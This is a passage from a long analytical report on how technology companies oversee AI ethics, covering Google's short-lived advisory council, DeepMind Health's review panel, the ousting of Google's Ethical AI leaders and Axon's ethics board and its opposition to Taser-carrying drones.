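James's expertise was in local, state and federal government, and Google's biography of her lists no work on technology. The same is true of Burns, a career diplomat whom the open letter did not mention, so a lack of technical knowledge cannot explain the protest. Patrick Lin, who directs an ethics research group at California Polytechnic State University, complained to MIT Technology Review that the council had only one philosopher, and said nobody would set up a council on AI law with only one lawyer. Bryson answered such criticism by saying that ATEAC was an advisory council on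 technology, not an ethics board, and that not all its members needed to know about ethics. That is hard to reconcile with Walker's announcement, which tied the council's work to what he called an "ethical charter".

The people who wrote the letter wanted representation, and they asked Google to put people from vulnerable communities at the centre of its decisions. Google had never offered representation. Walker said the members would speak only for themselves, and Google employees told Bryson that no member was meant to represent a particular class of people.

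Belonging to an affected group does not give a person a mandate to speak for it. If it did, James would have had as good a claim to a seat as anyone on the list. She is a Black woman, and the programs in *Gender Shades* made most of their mistakes on darker-skinned women. At the age of 12, she was among two dozen Black children who integrated a white school in Richmond, Virginia. She still could not have spoken for transgender people, who have their own reasons to worry about software that sorts faces into male and female.

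James's supporters argued mainly for political balance. Heritage Foundation's *Google Caves to the Intolerant Left, Betraying Its Own Ideals* presents her as a conservative voice in a left-leaning industry. James wrote that Heritage depended on Google's search engine and YouTube to reach its audience, and that she was concerned about reports that Google suppressed conservative views. Being asked to join had reassured her.

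A balance of views is useful when a company is deciding whether to sell face recognition to the police, because people who agree on every error rate may still disagree about how far to trust the police with it. It adds nothing to a bias test, because an error rate of 35% is the same whatever the reader's views.

There was a reasonable case for including James. A council without conservatives would have had little influence on conservative users or on the legislators whose votes any American law on AI would need. James would have been one of eight members, with no power to block anything, and she expected the others to question her about her views. In a 2024 postscript, Bryson noted that Trump's allies had later attacked James, and that Heritage had replaced her with a president who wanted to institutionalise "Trumpism". This seems to imply that the protesters had driven away someone they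 could have worked with.

With James on the council, transgender employees would have had to see Google take ethical advice on products that might misidentify them from someone who publicly disputed who they were. This objection did not depend on her being a conservative, although she took it that way. Sam Gregory of the human rights organisation Witness told MIT Technology Review that an AI board should work from international human rights law, and that this rules out anyone with a record of discrimination. James denied having such a record, and wrote of her "absolute unconditional acceptance of every member of the human family". Applying Gregory's rule to her therefore requires someone to decide whether opposing the Equality Act counts as discrimination.

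Having a conservative on the council is easier to defend than the way Google chose one. If the company wanted political balance, it also needed somebody from the other side of the same dispute, and it named nobody from a gay or transgender organisation. It also did not publish its selection criteria, which Bryson learned by asking. Google had looked for people who knew things it didn't, came from varied backgrounds, spoke bluntly, and could still listen and change their minds. If the announcement had included those criteria and a reason for each appointment, employees could at least have argued about the reasons. According to the letter, the person who took credit for appointing James said only that she was there for "diversity of thought".

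Gibbens's appointment raised a different problem. A council advising on military AI should probably include someone who has worked on military drones. But the head of a drone company may gain from lenient advice, and declaring her interests would not have changed that. Google could have asked her to give evidence to the council without making her a member.

### A council without stated powers

If Google had replaced James and Gibbens with two people whom everyone accepted, the council would presumably have met in April and discussed the face recognition policy. After that, everything would have depended on Google. Walker's announcement did not mention any right for the council to see products before release, delay them, commission research or receive a reply to its advice. According to ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI*, Walker wanted to see what agenda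 the members would set, so the council could at least have influenced what it discussed.

Several of the specialists in MIT Technology Review thought this arrangement would have failed with any membership. Rashida Richardson of the AI Now Institute said ethics boards need real authority and must answer to the public, which otherwise cannot tell whether a board provides moral guidance or just approves what the company wants. Gregory wanted the group to be able to reject projects. Irina Raicu, who runs the internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, doubted that four meetings a year could change the direction of products that engineers revise continually. The writer Adam Greenfield could not imagine any panel's recommendation stopping a company from doing what the market demands.

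Greenfield's view is too sweeping, because employees had already made Google give up the Maven contract. But there were thousands of them and Google needed their work, while the council's eight outside members had other jobs and no comparable leverage.

Google could have modestly improved the council without giving it a veto. Boing Boing's *Googler uprising leads to shut down of AI ethics committee* (2019) quotes Kelsey Piper of Vox, who broke the news of the closure, as suggesting that a better board would meet more often and make specific recommendations in public. Under her proposal, Google would then say publicly whether it had followed them and why.

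Bryson replied that the council was meant to let Google hear from people it would never have employed, and that nobody had ever intended it to control the company. Consulting outsiders in this way is sensible when a company is unsure about a draft, and there are signs that Google was. It is less useful when a company already knows what it wants. Jake Metcalf, a researcher at the institute Data & Society, said companies are comfortable with ethics as the daily work of reducing harm but "terrified" of it as a judgement about whether a whole product line should exist. An advisory council of the right people might have helped Google with the daily work, but it could have influenced decisions about whole product lines only if Google had let it.

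The council's lack of powers also made the choice of members more contentious. It had issued no findings or decisions, so employees could judge it only by its list of names. Giving it powers would not have ended the dispute over James, since people who objected to her as an adviser would have objected even more if she had a veto. With other members, the council might have lasted until December, but it still could not have obliged Google to act on its advice.

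Anna Lauren Hoffmann of the University of Washington advised Google to focus instead on strengthening the employees who stood up for vulnerable groups. But by early 2021, both leaders of Google's Ethical AI team had lost their jobs.

### DeepMind Health's independent reviewers

DeepMind, the London AI company that Google bought in 2014, had already designed a better review body. When it founded DeepMind Health in February 2016 to work with British hospitals, it also announced a panel of nine independent reviewers. Mustafa Suleyman, the co-founder in charge, wrote that he wanted them "to yell at us". He said he had picked people known for speaking bluntly and had not known any of them before.

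DeepMind Health's independent reviewers had a stronger position than Google later offered ATEAC. According to the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2017), they signed no secrecy agreement, could speak freely to the press, and had almost unrestricted access to the company's work. They set their own agenda, had their own secretariat and £50,000 a year, and could hire any expert without asking DeepMind. Their only obligation was to publish an annual report. Suleyman admitted that the company's lawyers had needed some persuading to do without secrecy agreements.

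The panel used the money to buy expertise its members lacked. Its chair, Julian Huppert, was a former member of parliament, and another member, Eileen Burbidge, was a venture capitalist. Neither could be expected to test software for security flaws, so the panel commissioned security tests, along with a legal opinion and a study of how clinicians would use Streams, DeepMind Health's phone app for warning doctors and nurses of acute kidney injury. Because no board can include every kind of expert, commissioning outside work like this is a practical solution.

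Quartz's *Even the experts probing DeepMind aren't clear how it uses health data* reported that after a year of special access, DeepMind's reviewers still seemed unsure how the company applied AI to health data. Part of the confusion may have been about its Streams app, which used a standard National Health Service formula and no machine learning.

The reviewers also arrived too late to prevent the company's worst mistake. DeepMind began working with the Royal Free hospital trust in London in July 2015, before the panel existed. In July 2017 the UK's data protection regulator found that the trust had broken the law when it gave DeepMind patients' records to test Streams. The reviewers' lawyer had reached a similar view of DeepMind's role, that it was processing data on the hospital's behalf, but the regulator, unlike the reviewers, could make a binding ruling.

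The panel's influence is clearer in what DeepMind Health changed afterwards. In 2017 the panel criticised the company for doing too little to involve the public and urged it to publish its contracts with hospitals. A year later the DeepMind Health Independent Review Panel (2018) found that public involvement had changed more than any other part of the company's work. DeepMind Health had set up a group of over 50 patients and carers and put new hospital contracts on its website. It had also removed a button from Streams that the panel's experts considered ambiguous, which asked clinicians to answer yes or no to whether they would see a patient.

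The same report gives a good example of why inviting people is not enough to make a group representative. The patient group lacked people from ethnic minorities and poorer backgrounds. DeepMind Health paid its members in shopping vouchers for Marks & Spencer, a fairly expensive British chain, and the reviewers pointed out that this put the poorest at the greatest disadvantage. They told the company to treat the payments as a barrier to taking part and fix them urgently.

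The reviewers were less independent in how their members were chosen. Under a new system they agreed to in 2018, their chair and a DeepMind representative would nominate new members, but DeepMind's head of applied AI would have the final say. That power could have mattered a great deal if the panel had lasted. The reviewers also agreed to give the company at least five working days' notice before publishing anything outside the annual report, which seems harmless.

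In its June 2018 report, DeepMind Health's review panel asked what would happen if Alphabet, which owns both Google and DeepMind, told DeepMind Health to break its promises. The panel recommended finding ways to make public commitments survive a change of leadership or a decision by the owners. On November 13, DeepMind announced that it was transferring DeepMind Health to Google, saying the move would help Streams reach more hospitals. Research Professional News reported that the panel would close as a result. Three new reviewers had joined it that year.

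The reviewers had an agreement with DeepMind Health, and once the unit moved, no agreement obliged Google to keep them, so nobody had to dismiss or overrule them. A contract with Alphabet, binding on whichever subsidiary ran the hospital work, might have saved the panel. A clause in the hospitals' own contracts that made outside review a condition of using Streams might also have saved it. Either would have had to be in place before the company wanted to reorganise.

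Google announced ATEAC four and a half months later. It had the example of a mixed panel that controlled its own budget, had wide access to the company's work and wrote its own reports. Walker's announcement mentioned no such budget or access for ATEAC, and Google, not the council, was to publish the planned report.

### Whom companies consult in practice

Two bodies at related companies are limited evidence about the industry. In *Stakeholder Participation for Responsible AI Development*, Kallina, Bohné and Singh (2025) compared what official guidance recommends with what developers do. They read 56 documents from 29 organisations, including governments, international bodies and campaign groups, but no companies. They then surveyed 130 people who work on AI and interviewed ten of them for about an hour each. The survey asked mostly about one system each person had worked on, to learn what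 they had done rather than what they intended.

The guidance supports the argument for mixed expertise. Of the 29 organisations, 26 wanted to involve outsiders to better understand the setting in which a system operates, and 22 to help predict risks. Besides gaining expertise, 26 wanted to shift some power over decisions towards the people affected.

The developers had other reasons. They most often involved outsiders to understand their needs (58%) or concerns (52%), or to make the product easier to use (48%). Only 11% wanted to give affected people a say. The choice of whom to involve followed the same pattern:

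| Group | Developers who said their system affected it | Developers who involved it |
|---|---|---|
| Affected people who do not use the system | 32% | 11% |
| The general public | 28% | 4% |

By contrast, 58% involved typical users. This matters because the people at risk, such as the patients whom the hospital algorithm scored, are often not users. Kallina and colleagues also tested whether developers were more likely to involve a group they expected the system to affect, and found no significant difference. With only 130 respondents, the test could have missed a small difference.

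Consultation also came late. Developers mostly showed outsiders a prototype (42%) or tested how easily they could use the product (41%), after someone had already decided what it was for. None of the ten interviewees had worked out a system's purpose with users or other affected people, and nearly all said that management or a client had imposed it. Consultation at that stage would have been too late to change what the hospital algorithm predicted.

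Ethics specialists had little say in which outsiders companies involved. Asked who made that decision, 44% of respondents named the developers, 35% senior executives and 35% the legal team. Only 14% named an "ethics owner". One interviewee found serious risks to a vulnerable group and reported them to management, who worried only about bad publicity that might affect the company's figures.

The sample has weaknesses. Most respondents came from a paid survey site that could not select for AI workers directly, and they were mainly men in the UK. Kallina and colleagues recruited people with an advertisement about involving stakeholders, which probably attracted those who already cared about it. If so, ordinary practice is worse than these figures suggest. Their results agree with earlier research they cite. A review of 80 academic projects that involved outsiders found that most gave them no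 influence over the main objectives, and Groves and colleagues found that developers who favoured public participation rarely saw it at their own companies.

Kallina and colleagues think companies are unlikely to change on their own, because the people they leave out bring in no revenue. They propose a compulsory impact assessment at the start of a project, in which the company would explain how it had agreed the system's purpose with the communities the system affects. A company could still complete the assessment after a single meeting with people it had chosen because they agreed with it. The regulator would need to know who took part, who picked them, and what the company changed because of them.

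## The dismissal of the leaders of Google's Ethical AI team

Google's best-known internal critics belonged to its Ethical AI team, a research group of about 12 people led by Timnit Gebru and Margaret Mitchell. Critics on staff could talk to Google's engineers and get products changed, whereas an outside council like the one Google set up in 2019 knows only what the company tells it. Gebru left in December 2020 after a dispute over a research paper, and Google dismissed Mitchell in February 2021.

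### The team's place in the company

Mitchell came to Google from Microsoft in 2016 and formed the team in late 2017. Gebru, a co-author of *Gender Shades*, joined as co-leader in September 2018. *What Really Happened When Google Ousted Timnit Gebru* (Simonite, 2021) gives the fullest account of their time there. The team belonged to Google Brain, the company's best-known AI laboratory. Both leaders reported to Samy Bengio, a senior researcher whom they came to regard as an ally. Megan Kacholia, a vice-president of engineering, and Jeff Dean, the head of research, ranked above him.

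The team's main job was research, and it influenced products mostly by persuasion. After members noticed that Gmail's suggested replies assumed an engineer was a "he", one spoke quietly to an engineer on the project, and Gmail eventually stopped suggesting gendered pronouns. Mitchell sometimes wrote the code for a safeguard herself because the company did not regularly assign engineers to such work. The team also helped persuade Google to limit its face recognition service to identifying public figures for vetted media customers, while Microsoft and Amazon sold theirs for almost any purpose.

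The team's most lasting invention was the model card, a short document that describes where a model works well and where it is likely to fail. Google's cloud division began publishing model cards.

A team with no veto could change products and even cost the company some revenue, but it depended on other people's willingness to involve it. In September 2020, 40 Google employees met to discuss the future of large language models, programs that learn to predict text by training on enormous amounts of it. Two other responsible AI teams attended, but nobody had invited anyone from Gebru and Mitchell's team.

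### The "Stochastic Parrots" paper

That same month Gebru asked Emily Bender, a linguist at the University of Washington, whether she had written about the ethics of these models. She had not, so they decided to write a paper together, with one of Bender's graduate students, Mitchell and three other members of the Google team. They ran no new experiments. They drew on earlier studies to make four arguments, which appear in the published version by Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*:

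- Training is expensive and polluting. One earlier study estimated that a particularly demanding training method emitted 284 tonnes of carbon dioxide, compared with about 5 tonnes a year for the average person. The people whom climate change hurts first are among the least likely to benefit from the models.
- Nobody can check the training data. Google trained its model BERT on 16 gigabytes of text and a later one, Switch-C, on 745. Most of the text comes from the internet, where some groups write far more than others. OpenAI chose the training pages for GPT-2 from links on Reddit, and 67% of Reddit's American users were men. Developers should therefore collect only as much text as they can afford to document.
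- Companies and researchers spend effort on ever larger models that they could spend on other methods, which might come closer to understanding language.
- Readers find meaning in fluent text even when there is none behind it, so the models could mislead people or help someone deceive them.

The title compares a language model to a parrot, which repeats words without knowing what they mean. An academic who saw the submitted paper told Simonite it was "middle of the road", and Mitchell had expected people to find it boring.

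### From approval to departure

Gebru had told Google's communications staff about the paper early on. She had also mentioned it to Dean, who replied that he would learn from reading it. According to Vice, she submitted it for internal review on October 7 and received approval the next day. The authors then sent it to an academic conference on fairness in computing.

About a week before Thanksgiving, Kacholia called Gebru to a video meeting at short notice. She told Gebru to withdraw the paper or remove the Google authors' names by November 27. By Gebru's account, Kacholia said that product leaders and others in the company had judged the work unacceptable, but was vague about why. Kacholia gave Bengio a document listing the paper's faults and told him to read it to Gebru but not send it to her. Gebru's notes record complaints that the paper treated its subjects "casually" and was too bleak.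 The document also claimed that Google had engineered all its uses of language models to avoid the problems the paper described.

Gebru spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply, in which she asked how she could revise the paper. Kacholia answered on Monday by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the names.

On Tuesday, December 1, Gebru sent two emails. In one, she told Kacholia that she would take her name off the paper if Google explained who had reviewed it and how, and set up a more transparent process for future papers. Otherwise she would leave, after taking time to make sure her team was stable. She sent the other to an internal list for women at Google Brain and their allies. In it, she accused the company of silencing marginalised people, advised her colleagues to stop writing documents about diversity, and suggested looking for ways to put pressure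 on Google from outside. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* prints this second email in full.

Kacholia rejected the conditions the next day and wrote that "the end of your employment should happen faster than your email reflects". She also said that parts of the email to the list were inconsistent with what Google expected of a manager. Google closed Gebru's account while she was on holiday, and she first heard from a member of her team that she had "resigned".

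### Two accounts

Gebru says that Google fired her for questioning an order to suppress her research and for speaking up about its treatment of women and Black employees. Dean gave Google's version in an email to staff, which Platformer also published. He wrote that the authors shared the paper a day before the conference deadline, although the company required two weeks' notice, and submitted it without waiting for comments. Reviewers from several departments then found, he said, that it "didn't meet our bar for publication". According to Dean, Gebru threatened to leave unless Google revealed everyone it had consulted and exactly what they had said, and the company accepted "her decision to resign".

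The two sides largely agree on the sequence of events. Gebru said she would stay only under certain conditions, which Google was free to refuse. But she had offered to leave later, and Google ended her employment immediately, partly because of her conduct. Google would not have needed to cite her conduct if it were only accepting a resignation, so "fired" seems more accurate.

Dean criticized the paper for ignoring newer research on making models more efficient and less biased. Reuters' *Google pledges changes to research oversight after internal revolt* reports that he later told staff it was wrong to cite emissions data "off by close to a factor of a hundred". If he was right, the figure needed correcting, but Gebru defended the citation. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) found that the draft had 128 references and did mention some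 work on cheaper models and on measuring bias. Researchers normally deal with a missing citation by adding it, which Gebru had asked to be allowed to do. The conference's reviewers accepted the paper.

Dean's account of the procedure is also open to doubt. Vice reported that colleagues who organised to support Gebru used data from Google's internal reviews to dispute the two-week rule. Nicolas Le Roux, a Google researcher in Montreal, said that reviewers had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

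It is still unclear who decided to stop the paper. One employee told Simonite that resistance to research grew as it came closer to search and advertising, Google's most powerful divisions. Others suspected a turf war with the responsible AI teams that worked more closely with products.

### How Google reviewed other papers

Google had begun to tighten its control over research before this dispute. *Google Adds Extra Scrutiny of Its Scientists’ Research on ‘Sensitive Topics’* (2020), a Reuters report in Insurance Journal, describes a procedure that employees said began in June 2020. Researchers had to consult legal, policy and public relations staff before studying certain subjects, including China, the oil industry and bias in Google's own services. Reuters could not establish whether Gebru's paper went through this procedure.

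In at least three cases, Google asked authors not to show its technology in a bad light. A manager told researchers to "take great care to strike a positive tone" in a paper on recommendation software, the kind that picks videos on YouTube. The draft had warned that such software could promote disinformation and unfair results. The published version said it could promote accurate information and fairness, and no longer mentioned any Google product. The manager had also told the researchers that they did not need to hide the real challenges, but the changes suggest that the published version left some out.

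Another paper showed that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training material. One of its authors, Nicholas Carlini, complained to hundreds of colleagues that company lawyers had made him replace "concerns" with "considerations" and "dangers" with "risks", and delete references to Google's technology. Google told Reuters that it did not object to the topic and that its lawyers had corrected legal terms used inaccurately. Legal accuracy could be a reason to remove a word like "breach", but hardly to replace "concerns" with "considerations".

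### Mitchell's dismissal

Mitchell suspected that discrimination had played a part in Gebru's departure. Sources inside Google told Simonite that Mitchell wrote a script to search her company email for notes she had kept on incidents she considered discriminatory. The search set off a security system, and Google suspended her in January 2021 and dismissed her on February 19. In a statement quoted in Axios' *Google fires another AI ethics leader* (2021), the company said a review had confirmed that she broke its conduct and security rules several times. It said she had taken confidential business documents and other employees' private data.

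Mitchell said she had acted to raise concerns about race and gender inequity and about Gebru's dismissal. Her explanation and Google's can both be true, since notes about discrimination at work would probably contain private information about colleagues. Google's case against her is harder to judge than its case against Gebru because the published accounts do not make clear what was in the files. But it rests on a rule that most large companies have and enforce.

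### Protest and reorganisation

MIT Technology Review (2020) reported that by December 15, 2020, more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a petition that called Gebru's dismissal "unprecedented research censorship". The remaining members of her team wrote to Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, to demand an apology, her reinstatement and Kacholia's removal from their reporting line. Nine Democrats in Congress also wrote to him.

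Academics had some leverage over Google because it publishes so much research. VentureBeat (2020) reported that computer scientists had begun refusing to review the company's papers, when Google was the largest contributor to AI conferences. The conference that had accepted "Stochastic Parrots" dropped Google as a sponsor. Luke Stark of the University of Western Ontario turned down a $60,000 grant from the company. David Baker, a director who had worked there for 16 years, resigned over Gebru's treatment. *Google AI research manager quits after two ousted from group* (Grant, Eidelson and Bass, 2021) reported that Bengio had announced in April 2021 that he was leaving too. He went to Apple. Dean later admitted that Google's reputation had suffered among people interested in AI ethics.

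On February 18, the day before it dismissed Mitchell, Google put Marian Croak, a Black vice-president of engineering, in charge of ten teams working on responsible AI, including Ethical AI. Croak had asked to see a copy of Gebru's paper the previous autumn. Kacholia would no longer oversee these researchers. But Croak reported to Dean, according to Fortune (2021), so they still worked under an executive who had rejected the paper.

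Dean apologised for not handling Gebru's exit "with more sensitivity" and announced that progress on diversity would count in top executives' performance reviews. Personnel staff would also look at "sensitive" departures, according to Soga TV's *Google rethinks how it handles ‘sensitive’ employee exits*. Dean admitted that the review of sensitive topics "is and was confusing" and asked Zoubin Ghahramani, a senior research director, to clarify the rules. Google planned to introduce a questionnaire by mid-2021 to assess each project's risk, and said that most papers would need no extra checks.

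These changes met part of Gebru's demand for a more transparent process. They may also have given more influence to the people she had been arguing with. A Google source told Simonite that projects on sensitive or commercial subjects would need more input from lawyers and product teams.

### Critics who answered to management

In October 2019 Dean had presented BERT to journalists as an improvement to Google's search engine. When one asked whether BERT might learn sexist language, he said that Google checked for such problems in every launch that used machine learning, and cited the work of people like Mitchell and Gebru. A year later he and Kacholia rejected Mitchell and Gebru's paper about the risks of the same kind of model. The team's reputation helped Google sell the technology, and the executives promoting it could decide what the team published.

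Dean ran research, not the search business, and he may have sincerely thought the paper poor, but the process left him no way to prove it. When a company with a stake in the answer rejects a critical study in secret, outsiders can't tell whether it acted fairly or out of self-interest. Gebru couldn't know either, because nobody would say who the reviewers were. According to Simonite, Google said its managers feared she would spread the reviewers' comments around the company.

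Bengio had given the team some protection, but only as far as his own authority extended. Neither Gebru nor Mitchell had the legal independence of an EU data protection officer. In her interview with MIT Technology Review, Gebru asked for labour and whistle-blower protection for researchers in her position. Without it, she said, they risked doing what Mitchell called "fig leaf" work. A law that covers only reports of illegal conduct would not obviously have helped, because a survey of known risks is not such a report.

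Microsoft, Gebru's previous employer, had been more tolerant. While she worked there, she and Buolamwini published *Gender Shades*, which reported embarrassing results for a Microsoft product, and she gave her bosses little warning. A product manager questioned her, but the research laboratory then promoted a *New York Times* article about the study on its home page. Microsoft deliberately kept its researchers at some distance from the business, which may explain the difference. However, face analysis probably mattered less to Microsoft than language models did to Google, so the two cases are not fully comparable.

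### The employer's side

Any employer that publishes research under its own name needs to review it, because a paper may reveal a trade secret, expose personal data or be wrong, and readers will hold the company responsible. Employers also have to enforce rules of conduct, including against people whose cause is good. Gebru was a manager, and she had told hundreds of colleagues to stop work on company programmes. One Google researcher told Simonite that Gebru's behaviour was "very far outside the norm". If ethics staff were exempt from the rules on confidential files, colleagues would have good reason not to share files with them.

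Google would also have let the paper appear without its employees' names. A version appeared in March 2021, with Gebru listed under her own organisation, Black in AI, and one author calling herself "Shmargaret Shmitchell". Mitchell said through her lawyer that she had removed her name on the company's orders.

All this justifies having a review, but not the kind Gebru got. A review with named reviewers, written reasons and a chance to revise could still have protected Google's secrets and the accuracy of its research. Google could also have let someone outside the research division hear an appeal. In April 2021 some founding editors of a new AI ethics journal proposed that industry researchers disclose who had vetted their work and how, which would do little harm to a company whose reviews were fair. Questions of conduct also need an independent judge, because an executive whom an employee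 has just criticised is badly placed to decide whether the criticism was misconduct. Even people at Google who disapproved of Gebru's behaviour thought the company had handled her clumsily.

### Google's review structure in 2025 and 2026

Google now describes AI ethics review mainly as part of launching a product. According to its *Responsible AI Progress Report* (2025), executives with responsible AI expertise examine test results, safeguards and remaining risks before deciding whether to launch. The requirements depend on the product. An application for children may need parental controls, and one that generates images or sound must mark them as made by AI. The report also has a page on model cards, which are now standard across the industry.

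Google's *Progress Report* (2026) describes three kinds of body:

| Body | What it does | Power |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind's Launch Review forum | Reviews new AI models | Approves releases |
| Central expert risk reviews and forums for particular applications | Review products built on the models | Part of the launch process |
| AGI Futures Council, made up of senior managers and Alphabet directors | Considers the long-term effects of artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities | Recommends |

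The Launch Review forum has the formal authority that the Ethical AI team lacked, and it acts when a refusal matters most. But it is a management body, and its independence is hard to assess because Google's description of it does not name its members or mention any release they have refused. The AGI Futures Council has access to Alphabet's directors, which few ethics boards have, but its members already run the company.

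Google has also changed the principles that these bodies apply. The version that Pichai published in 2018, after the protests over Project Maven, listed things Google would not build, including, according to Data Center Dynamics, weapons, technology likely to cause overall harm, and surveillance that violated international norms. Google removed the list in February 2025. It now promises "appropriate human oversight" and due diligence in line with "widely accepted principles of international law and human rights", the Jersey Evening Post (2025) reported. The company now pursues projects whose likely benefits "substantially outweigh" the foreseeable risks.

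Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice-president, defended the change. They said the technology had evolved rapidly since 2018 and that "democracies should lead in AI development" (Fortune, 2025). US Senator Edward Markey's office published a letter to Google that called some of the new language vague. The defence is a reasonable argument for working with democratic governments, and a fixed list can become outdated, but the list gave a reviewer with little power something to rely on. An employee who objected to a weapons project in 2019 could point to a published promise, whereas since the revision the same employee has to persuade executives that the risks are too large compared with the benefits.

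Google gets some outside scrutiny of its models. Before releasing Gemini 3 in late 2025, it gave early access to the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and obtained assessments from independent testers such as Apollo Research. Google can't dismiss these outside testers as it dismissed Mitchell, but it can decide whom to invite next time.

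## Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon, an Arizona company, makes the Taser, a stun gun that about 94% of American police agencies use, and is the country's largest producer of police body cameras. In April 2018 it set up an external board to advise it on AI products for the police. The board saw products before their release, published its advice, and had Axon's written promise to consult it. Google's council, set up a year later, had no stated powers and never met. Axon's arrangement worked fairly well for four years, until the company announced a plan to station Taser-carrying drones in schools and nine board members resigned.

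### Access, pay and secrecy

More than 40 civil rights and technology groups protested as the board prepared for its first meeting, as Segarra (2018) reported in *Police Body Cameras Could Get Facial Recognition Technology*. Citing *Gender Shades*, they told the board in an open letter that live face recognition on body cameras was unethical in all circumstances. They also wanted people from heavily policed communities at the centre of the board's work. Axon had invited civil liberties and racial justice campaigners to join, but most declined, some because they would have had to sign a secrecy agreement.

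The *First Report of the Axon AI & Policing Technology Ethics Board* (2019) lists 11 members, including lawyers, technologists, people with police careers and "at least one member from affected communities". The members admitted that the group was not as diverse as it should be. Axon chose the first members, and they suggested later members, whom the existing board approved. Each member could receive $5,000 a year and another $5,000 for each of the two annual meetings, though some declined the meeting fee or gave it to charity.

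Members signed limited secrecy agreements. They could not discuss a product while Axon was developing it, but they could speak freely once the company had made it public. If Axon abandoned the product, they had to keep it secret. They had less freedom to speak than DeepMind Health's reviewers, who had signed no secrecy agreement, but they learned of Axon's plans early enough to influence a design before changes became expensive.

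Axon also accepted published operating principles. It promised to let the board discuss any new AI application or police technology that might carry substantial ethical risks, and to consult the board before launching a product that raised ethical concerns. It promised to explain what its algorithms were for, what data they were trained on and how someone might misuse them. Employees with concerns could go to an Axon manager outside the AI team or to board member Tracy Ann Kosa.

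At first Axon kept these promises so thoroughly that its presentations left little time for discussion at meetings. The company then began sending short videos in advance. It also paid the Policing Project, a centre at New York University's law school that promotes democratic control of the police, $20,000 towards the cost of preparing agendas and drafting reports. The centre's director, the law professor Barry Friedman, was a member of the board and later chaired it.

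Judged by the questions Schuett and colleagues ask about a board's design, Axon's board had good access to information but was weaker on power. It could advise the company but could not approve or block a product.

### The board's record before 2022

The board spent more of its early work on face recognition than on any other technology. Members considered three uses they expected to be relatively uncontroversial: identifying a driver who had forgotten her licence, finding missing people whose families had registered them, and recognising people on a short "most wanted" list. All three proved complicated. For example, a driver might not feel free to refuse a scan, and a false match with the wanted list could make an officer expect trouble from an innocent person.

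In June 2019 the board advised Axon not to put face recognition on its cameras. The software performed poorly in the conditions where body cameras are used, and it made more mistakes with women, young people and people of colour. The board would reconsider only when the software was far more accurate and worked equally well for all groups. It also wanted evidence that the technology would solve a real problem, and an open, democratic decision in each place that adopted it.

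Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, accepted the advice. According to Complex, he said that Axon would not sell face matching on its body cameras "at this time", which left the company free to do so later. The decision required little immediate change, because Axon had told the board that none of its staff were then working on face matching for a product.

Axon made a bigger concession when it withdrew a new tool for collecting data from social media websites after the board objected. Nine members later listed this among their successes in the Policing Project's *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022). They also took credit for a Community Advisory Coalition, which Axon created after they insisted that its real customers were the public, not the police.

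The board had less control over automated licence plate readers, cameras that record the number plates of passing cars. It influenced how Axon sold them, but only after the company had decided to do so. Axon announced in October 2019 that it would start making the readers, and the board published a report on them the same day, according to the Policing Project's *As Axon eyes entry into Automated License Plate Reader market* (2019). The board's 15 recommendations included public review before the police used the readers and not treating an alert alone as grounds for stopping a car, according to EPIC's *Axon Ethics Board* (2019). The Record's *Axon still wants to put Taser drones in your kid's school* says that Axon eventually changed how it deployed the readers, and that the nine members credited the company with promoting legislation to control them.

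Axon also rejected some of the board's advice. The nine members mentioned "some prior occasions" without giving examples. Friedman did describe one long disagreement, about whether Axon should answer to communities or to the police forces that bought its products. He called it "a painful struggle" in an interview quoted in MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*.

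### The pilot the board voted against

In 2021 Axon told the board about Project ION, a Taser that police could attach to a drone or robot and fire remotely. A handheld Taser reaches at most 25 feet, so an officer facing an armed person may use a gun instead. *Axon's Project ION* (Friedman, Abd-Almageed and colleagues, 2023) gives the fullest account of what followed. The board set aside uses such as crowd control and border patrols, which several members thought plainly wrong. It considered only the case it found most persuasive, in which police would use the drone instead of a gun when an officer could not safely approach someone.

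Members spent a year on the question. They first designed the safest trial they could, so that they would be voting on a specific proposal instead of on armed drones in general. Their conditions included the following:

- The drone would never carry a lethal weapon, and a person would make each decision to fire.
- A lock would prevent firing until a supervisor had confirmed that the shot complied with the law and the agency's policy.
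- Officers would be at the scene and, unless it was unsafe, able to see both the drone and the suspect.
- Local legislators would have to authorise the drone, and the public would later be able to see video of each use.
- Independent auditors would check any AI that helped to aim the weapon for racial bias.
- Axon would vet its customers and be able to disable the drones of an agency that misused them.

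Axon also agreed to pay for a review of research on whether Tasers reduce the use of force. Only three studies gave evidence about cause and effect, and their results were mixed. After Chicago's police received Tasers, their use of force rose by 10% overall, and their use of guns did not fall. Incidents decreased, however, after Axon changed its training materials. In a British study, officers used force 23% more often on shifts when some of them carried Tasers, but more aggressive officers may have been the first to volunteer for the weapon. In a training exercise in Las Vegas, officers used Tasers in place of stronger kinds of force, but they were in no real danger.

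In May 2022 the board voted eight to four to advise Axon against the pilot, even assuming the company met all the board's conditions. The minority thought the safeguards were good enough for a trial in a few cities, given that American police shoot and kill more than 1,000 people a year. Some of them were persuaded mainly by the requirement for legislators' approval.

The board's majority had more doubts about the police than about the drone. The United States has some 18,000 police agencies, and many do not enforce their existing rules on Tasers. Courts often shield officers from lawsuits, and officers dismissed by one agency can find work at another without Axon knowing. A successful pilot in a well-run city would therefore be a poor guide to what might happen once Axon sold the drone widely. Improvements to the drone could not easily answer this argument, which would also apply to many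 other police technologies, including some that Axon already sold.

According to WIRED's *Axon's Taser-Drone Plans Prompt AI Ethics Board Resignations*, Axon first raised a pilot in 2021, and a majority of the board opposed it then too. Members knew the company could ignore their second refusal as well. They later wrote that this was why they had been firm about the controls. They had just begun work on a public report.

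### Two days' notice

In late May 2022, a gunman killed 21 children and teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. The following Tuesday, an Axon employee told Friedman that the company was about to announce drones for stopping such attacks and that the board had about 48 hours to respond, according to Protocol reporting cited by Security Magazine. Board members pleaded with Axon to wait. On Thursday, June 2, Smith announced that Axon had formally begun developing the drones.

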